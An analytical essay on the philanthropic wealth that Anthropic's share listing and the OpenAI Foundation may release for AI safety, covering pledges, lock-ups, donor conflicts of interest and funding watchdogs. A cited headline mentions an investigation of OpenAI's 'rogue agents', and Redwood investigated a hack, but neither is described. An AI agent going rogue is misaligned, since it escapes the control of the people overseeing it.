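In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to about $37 billion, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. She thought this could approach $100 billion a year if the two companies doubled in value and the donors gave faster. The money is for every kind of cause, and AI safety may get only a small part of it.

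Rich donors have usually given away much less than 10% of their wealth a year. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation held in July, the political theorist Rob Reich put the usual rate at 1% to 1.5%, even when the wealthy were under public pressure to give. Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce less than $6 billion a year at 1.5%, and $18.5 billion at 5%, the legal minimum for American private foundations. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving had said earlier in the conversation that 10% wasn't a crazy assumption for these donors, but warned that the range of possible outcomes was very wide.

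The share sale has since made Anthropic's part easier to estimate. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports a TechCrunch estimate of $156 billion for three of the promises, at a share price of about $95. That estimate excludes the founders' personal pledges. The table recalculates everything at $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

| Promise | Value at $83 a share | What could delay or reduce it |
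|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | No timetable for giving the money away |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20bn | Most can't sell or give many shares before spring 2027 |
| Company match on those pledges | $46bn | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112bn | Founders can change their minds |

Anthropic's match for employees' charitable pledges is unusually generous. The company gives three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, so an early employee who pledges $1 million directs $4 million to charity. It matches newer employees' pledges one to one. About half of the staff take part.

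The $70 billion Public Benefit Fund is the largest item after the founders' pledge and the least likely to pay for AI safety. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike a private foundation, it doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year or publish its tax returns, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. The main use Anthropic has suggested for the money is helping workers whom AI harms, perhaps through direct payments. It has ruled out lobbying and political giving, Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports. Nothing so far commits the fund to reducing catastrophic risk, so it would be a mistake to count it as safety money.

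The founders' pledge is the largest item and also the least binding. Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion early in 2026, about a third of its value at the listing. The founders could keep the pledge without losing their influence. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) describes a structure in which the seven together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions, and each could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how to cast those votes. A separate trust can appoint most of the board.

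### Two share listings

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy more, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading. They fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026), and were at $109.88 about a week later (AskTraders' *Anthropic Shares Trade 32% Above $83 IPO Price*).

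Those movements took the TechCrunch total from about $121 billion to $180 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by roughly $1.6 billion, close to the $1.85 billion Manifund expects all AI safety funders to give in 2026.

Little of this can reach a charity yet. Up to 303 million shares become sellable on 15 December, but most holders must wait until Anthropic reports its first-quarter 2027 results or mid-May, whichever comes first. Anyone with more than 0.5% of the company may have to wait until November 2027, though the founders can sell up to 29% of their holdings at the earlier date, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). Some staff already have cash, because in February Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares.

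OpenAI is further from going public than Anthropic. It filed IPO papers confidentially in June (Wheatley (2026), *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson (2026), *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*), but it had not set a date by 5 December. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) relays American press reports that OpenAI's revenue was running about 20% below its internal target for the quarter, and that it had found only $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The first of those reports relied on unnamed sources. If the reports are right, the OpenAI Foundation may have to wait longer than Anthropic's donors to turn its shares into cash.

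### How much might reach AI safety?

In July 2026 a writer on LessWrong guessed that about 7% of Anthropic's ownership would eventually fund good AI safety work. To calculate this, the writer divided the company among three groups of owners.

| Owners | Share of the company | Part that reaches good safety work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Staff | 24% | 14% | 3.4% |
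| Investors | 66% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 7.4% |

The investors' 3.5% comes from multiplying two guesses, that safety philanthropists hold 5% of the investors' shares and that they will donate 70% of their money well. The writer rounded the total down to 7%, called the numbers quick guesses and asked readers not to defer to them.

The result depends mostly on how much of the pledged money will go to good safety work. The table's 17% and 14% both imply a little over a fifth, because the founders have pledged 80% of their shares and the writer thought staff had pledged 65% of theirs. The total falls to about 4.7% if only a tenth of the pledged money goes to such work, and rises to about 12% if two-fifths does. The pledges don't specify causes, and donors with close ties to effective altruism may prefer to fund work on malaria or farm animal welfare.

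The listing confirms that the founders' 1.69 billion shares are about a tenth of the company, but the staff figure looks too high. At $83 a share, 65% of a 24% employee stake would be worth more than $230 billion, while TechCrunch's estimate of staff pledges at that price is about $66 billion, including the company's match. The two figures may not cover the same people or donations, since former employees also own shares and staff can donate outside the company's programme. But if TechCrunch's estimate is closer, the staff contribute about 1% of the company and the total falls to about 5%.

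The guess about investors is also hard to trust. Alphabet owns nearly 10% of Anthropic and Amazon close to 11%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). About a third of the investors' shares therefore belong to two companies with no plan to donate them to AI safety. The guess is right only if safety philanthropists own 3.3% of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $50 billion. People who invested in 2021 could conceivably own that much, but a guess is weak evidence for such a large sum.

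If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, 5% is $75 billion and 7% is $105 billion. The practical conclusion would hold even if both numbers were far too high, because a tenth of $75 billion would cover about four years of AI safety giving at the 2026 rate.

A commenter objected that the writer's standard for good work was too generous. The commenter thinks trying to pause AI is the most valuable thing to fund, and expects Anthropic's shareholders to fund mostly inoffensive research that AI companies would have done anyway. On this view, very little of the money might help even if nearly all of it went to work labeled AI safety.

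### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in late 2025, more than the endowment of the Gates Foundation. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking, the stake would be worth about $325 billion. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, or about 0.3% of that higher figure. A private foundation with the same assets would have to pay out around $16 billion a year. Berger says the OpenAI Foundation is technically a public charity, which has no such minimum, but he suspects it will eventually become a private foundation.

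The OpenAI Foundation funds AI safety through its AI resilience programme. In June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, about an eighth of the promised $1 billion. It hasn't published a list of grants, so outsiders don't know who will get the money, for how many years, or whether any of it will go to groups that want to restrain OpenAI. Manifund's guess of $250 million for 2026 would make the foundation the second-largest funder in the field, but so far the only evidence for that rank is one announcement.

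Reich also pointed out that the foundation could keep its promise to give away $1 billion by moving the money into a donor-advised fund, where it might stay for years. Berger expected the foundation to say it wasn't allowed to do that. The foundation's published grants should eventually show whether it did.

The foundation has hired at least one experienced grantmaker, Jacob Trefethen, who left Coefficient to lead the foundation's work on using AI to prevent and treat disease. That should improve the health grants but doesn't add anyone to AI resilience. Berger told Smith that Coefficient has also funded a lot of AI resilience work, and that the two organisations try to share notes. If they coordinate well, they can avoid paying twice for the same project, but the two largest funders may then have heard the same opinion of an applicant.

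The foundation has a deeper conflict of interest than an ordinary donor. Suppose it pays a research group that concludes OpenAI should delay its next model by six months. The delay could reduce the value of the foundation's shares, leaving it less money for future grants. But the foundation also has formal control over OpenAI, which no other safety funder has over an AI company, so it could require the delay. It is hard to predict from its public statements whether it would, and the history of OpenAI's earlier board gives reason for doubt.

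### Ties between the funders and Anthropic

Some of the field's main donors owned part of Anthropic long before its IPO. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested early, and Moskovitz's stake now belongs to a nonprofit that he and Cari Tuna haven't named. In October 2026 Coefficient adopted a policy of giving away company shares.

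Such steps address private gain but not other interests. If a donor's nonprofit still holds Anthropic shares, a higher share price gives it more to spend on causes the donor cares about. A sincere donor may find this incentive harder to resist than personal profit, because the money would do good. Moving shares also doesn't change anyone's friendships or their belief that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead.

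Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He now works at Anthropic, where he led the writing of the safety policy it published in February 2026. The policy recommends that independent bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and it requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky acknowledged on LessWrong that this is difficult because many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

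### Will donors favour work that suits their company?

Anthropic's donors can favour the company without anyone ordering them to. An engineer who thought building advanced AI was indefensible would probably have left, so those who stay and get rich mostly think the company's approach is reasonable. They are likely to fund research that makes Anthropic's models safer, and less likely to fund people who want to shut the company down. Transformer expects the sale of Anthropic's shares to benefit groups that run evaluations, do alignment research or write practical policy, with little going to PauseAI, MIRI and some others.

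PauseAI US campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, has said publicly that Coefficient doesn't fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

Coefficient does have ties to Anthropic. Its main donors invested in Anthropic, one of Coefficient's founders works there, and Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Anthropic's employees may also become some of Coefficient's largest clients, which gives Coefficient a reason not to offend them even if its present donors have no stake in the company.

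There is also evidence against Elmore's accusation. Most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Facebook, and Berger says Coefficient has no personal stake in the rivalry between the AI companies and is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Coefficient may have had other reasons for refusing PauseAI US. Good Ventures has avoided several kinds of grant that might reduce its political influence, and Coefficient's staff have turned down another advocacy group, which had no particular quarrel with Anthropic, because they doubted its skill and record. Transformer, which depends on Coefficient's money, also published the accusation in an article often critical of Coefficient and its likely new donors.

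Tallinn's giving is better evidence, because he is an investor in Anthropic and funds a group that opposes what Anthropic does. In 2025 his money paid for most or all of the $1.61 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process recommended for MIRI, which wants to stop the race to build superintelligent AI. Owning Anthropic shares therefore doesn't prevent a donor from funding its strongest critics. But evaluators chose that grant, and a process that lets one enthusiastic evaluator direct money is less likely to follow a donor's private preferences than staff who report to him.

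Elmore's accusation is therefore unproven, and probably wrong about motive. It could still be partly right about the result, because a funder that avoids controversial advocacy for its own reasons still leaves some of the AI companies' most determined opponents without its money. Coefficient could make the charge easier to test by publishing how often it funds and how often it rejects groups that call for binding limits on AI companies.

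Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards, and by March its employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians who support AI safety rules. So people with a stake in an AI company will sometimes fund supporters of regulation. But a rule that applies to every large developer may not put Anthropic at much of a disadvantage, since its rivals would have to follow it too. A donation to someone who wants a rule that Anthropic opposes would be a better test of whether these donors will go against the company's interests.

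Delays also don't necessarily hurt shareholders. In late November Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, and on 30 November its shares rose by about 16%. *Anthropic-Aktie* attributes the rise mainly to a recovery in AI stocks, although investors may also have been relieved that the delay made harsh regulation less likely. A permanent halt, however, would destroy much of the value that the donors plan to give away.

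### Who pays the watchdogs?

The conflict is most serious for organisations that test AI companies' models or investigate their accidents. When a donor's wealth depends on a company, a damaging report costs the donor money, and the watchdog's staff know this when they apply for their next grant. Even if they never falsify anything, this dependence could lead them to study a different problem or wait a month for more data before publishing.

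Organisations have chosen different rules.

| Organisation | Rule on money linked to AI companies |
|---|---|
| METR | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Astralis Foundation | Refuses money from major AI companies and their employees |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees |
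| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | Had published no rule on employees' donations by March 2026 |

METR's written rule would allow a gift from an ordinary Anthropic engineer who never deals with METR. METR told Transformer that it is much stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. As a result, it can't draw on what may become the field's largest source of money. If other watchdogs follow METR while research groups accept everything, the research groups could outgrow the watchdogs and hire away their staff.

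A strict rule can also miss money that arrives indirectly. An employee can give through a donor-advised fund without the recipient learning their name, or give to an adviser such as Longview, which then recommends a grant to the watchdog. To know how much of its income came from AI wealth, an organisation would have to ask its funders where their money came from. Refusing all such money may also make an organisation rely more on Coefficient, replacing a conflict of interest with the older problem of having one main donor.

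Epoch's experience shows what can go wrong when a company pays directly. OpenAI paid Epoch to build FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch didn't disclose the payment until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test, and Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. OpenAI may have used the problems fairly, but mathematicians who wrote them and readers who relied on the scores needed to know about the payment sooner. Forbidding such work would be a serious loss, since companies are natural customers for good tests, but disclosing the payment from the first day would have done Epoch little harm.

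Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face hack was funded differently. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Redwood's main support was a grant that Coefficient had made eight months earlier, worth $36,566,000 according to grant records cited by TNW (Smith gives $36 million). Because the grant came before the investigation and covered Redwood's research in general, it wasn't payment for a particular finding about the hack.

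Coefficient's historical tie is to Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, so a suspicious reader might expect Redwood to be too harsh on OpenAI. Access is a more practical worry, because OpenAI decided whom to invite and for how long, and an investigator who wants to be invited again has some reason to soften criticism. A rule about donations can't remove that dependence, but a law giving outside investigators a right of entry could, as could a contract signed before any accident.

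Philanthropy may still be the best available source of money. Berger argues that companies shouldn't regulate themselves, that governments move too slowly, and that their AI safety institutes struggle to keep staff. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, is enthusiastic about AI employees using their money to improve their own industry, since they know it better than any other subject. But he warns that they will find it hard to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is held accountable.

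### Income that depends on one or two share prices

A group that gets 60% of its budget from Anthropic's donors and 20% from the OpenAI Foundation does not have two independent sources of income, because bad news about AI would probably reduce the value of both companies. If both companies lost half their value and the donors cut their giving in proportion, the group would lose 40% of its budget.

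TNW argues that a crash in AI share prices could shrink the budget for checking AI just as the case for checking it got stronger. After a serious accident, for example, investors might sell AI shares while governments looked for experts to explain what had happened. But a crash could also mean that AI was advancing more slowly than expected, in which case the field would need less money for a while. Donors can't know in advance which kind of crash will happen.

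Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, says in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks* that the industry is in a bubble, though he also expects AI to create a lot of real value. Unlike FTX, Anthropic has a real business, with $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. Jeff Kaufman, who directs the biosecurity project SecureBio Detection, points out that even if the industry collapsed, nobody would claw back gifts of honestly earned shares. Grantees would therefore keep what they had already received but could lose any money they were still expecting.

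Donors can reduce this risk without finding new projects to fund. Once the lock-ups end, they can sell Anthropic shares and hold the proceeds in other investments until they are ready to give. The LessWrong writer recommends selling most of the shares as soon as possible, because safety donors as a group own far too much of one company. Many employees may not want to sell, since people who think AI will transform the economy tend to expect the share price to keep rising.

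### Spend now, or wait?

People who want donors to spend quickly argue that researchers need years of training and new institutions need years to earn trust. If advanced AI arrives in 2030, a donor who begins in 2029 will be too late to provide either. Reich, usually a critic of big philanthropy, thinks donors who believe their own companies' forecasts should spend fast, because these donors expect a dangerous period followed by great abundance, when there would be less need for charity.

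A dollar should also do more good before the new money arrives than after. Kaufman said he would probably time his own donations by this reasoning. In July, Coefficient did something similar in global health, raising its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion partly because it expected much more funding for such work later.

Delay also gives donors time to drift from their plans. David Callahan, editor of the magazine Inside Philanthropy, says very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. Wealth advisers encourage them to use donor-advised funds, which provide the tax benefit immediately but set no deadline for giving the money to a working charity. The firms that manage the funds earn fees for as long as the money stays. Berger is less worried, because these funds pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average, four times the minimum for a private foundation. Reich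 replies that some people leave their funds untouched for life, even if the average payout is high.

Supporters of waiting reply that money can't create good projects on demand. The field has few grantmakers, and its senior researchers can supervise only so many newcomers. If donors give several times as much money while relying on the same people, they will fund weaker projects, bid up salaries and perhaps pay for work that speeds up AI. Groups that expand because of pledges could have to lay off staff if the pledges fail, as many did after FTX collapsed.

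The LessWrong writer makes the most ambitious case for keeping a large reserve. The writer expects AI systems to do much of the research on AI safety at some point, and thinks donors could then do a great deal of good by buying computing power for them. Nobody can buy that research today, because the systems that would do it don't exist. Nonprofits, meanwhile, would need only a small part of the available money. If they spend $1.5 billion a year now, their spending grows 1.6-fold each year, and the donors' investments double each year, the cost of funding them indefinitely in today's money is

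$1.5 billion ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.6) ≈ $6.7 billion

On these numbers, donors with $75 billion could fund every nonprofit and still have most of their money left. But the result depends heavily on their investments doubling every year. If the investments grow only 1.7-fold a year, the cost rises to about $25 billion, and if they grow no faster than the nonprofits' spending, no fixed sum is enough. The writer called the calculation unstable, and several readers doubted that anyone could earn such returns on tens of billions of dollars. The writer also conceded that donors might not be able to buy computing power when they wanted it, because AI companies and their suppliers would own most of it and might prefer to keep it. The writer didn't think donors should stop giving now, and said the field was spending too little.

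The formula from the section on Coefficient Giving can help with the choice. In that formula, d is the value of a dollar after a wait, compared with an average dollar granted today. For an investor, it has three parts:

d = G × v × k

G is how much the money grows, v is how much good a later dollar does compared with a dollar today, and k is the chance that the donor still gives the money to the same cause. Suppose the money doubles, a later dollar does 60% as much good, and the donor has an 80% chance of following through. Then d is 0.96, and giving to an average project today is slightly better than waiting. If the donor is certain to follow through, d rises to 1.2 and waiting is better. If the projects available today are only half as good as the average, waiting is better in both cases.

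Holding Anthropic shares makes waiting to give look better than it is, because the shares grow most when donations are needed least. An example with two equally likely futures shows this, ignoring the risk that the donor loses the commitment to give. In one future, the shares quadruple, but so many other donors get rich that a dollar does only 20% as much good as it would today. In the other, the shares lose half their value, and donations are scarce enough that a dollar does 120% as much good. Multiplying the average growth (2.25) by the average value of a dollar (0.7) gives almost 1.6 times the good of giving today, which suggests waiting. But the gift would do 0.8 times as much good in the first future and 0.6 times as much in the second, so waiting does only 0.7 times as much good on average.

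Giving quickly makes the most sense for things that take years to develop, such as trained researchers, grantmakers and trusted institutions. It makes the least sense for computing power and for projects whose only attraction is that they could absorb a lot of money. A donor can also give at once and let the recipient spend slowly. An endowment of $200 million, invested outside the AI industry and paying out 5% a year, would give a watchdog $10 million a year. The watchdog would still have taken money from someone with an interest in its findings, and METR might refuse it for that reason. But the donor couldn't withdraw the money after an unwelcome report, and a fall in Anthropic's share price wouldn't shrink the endowment.
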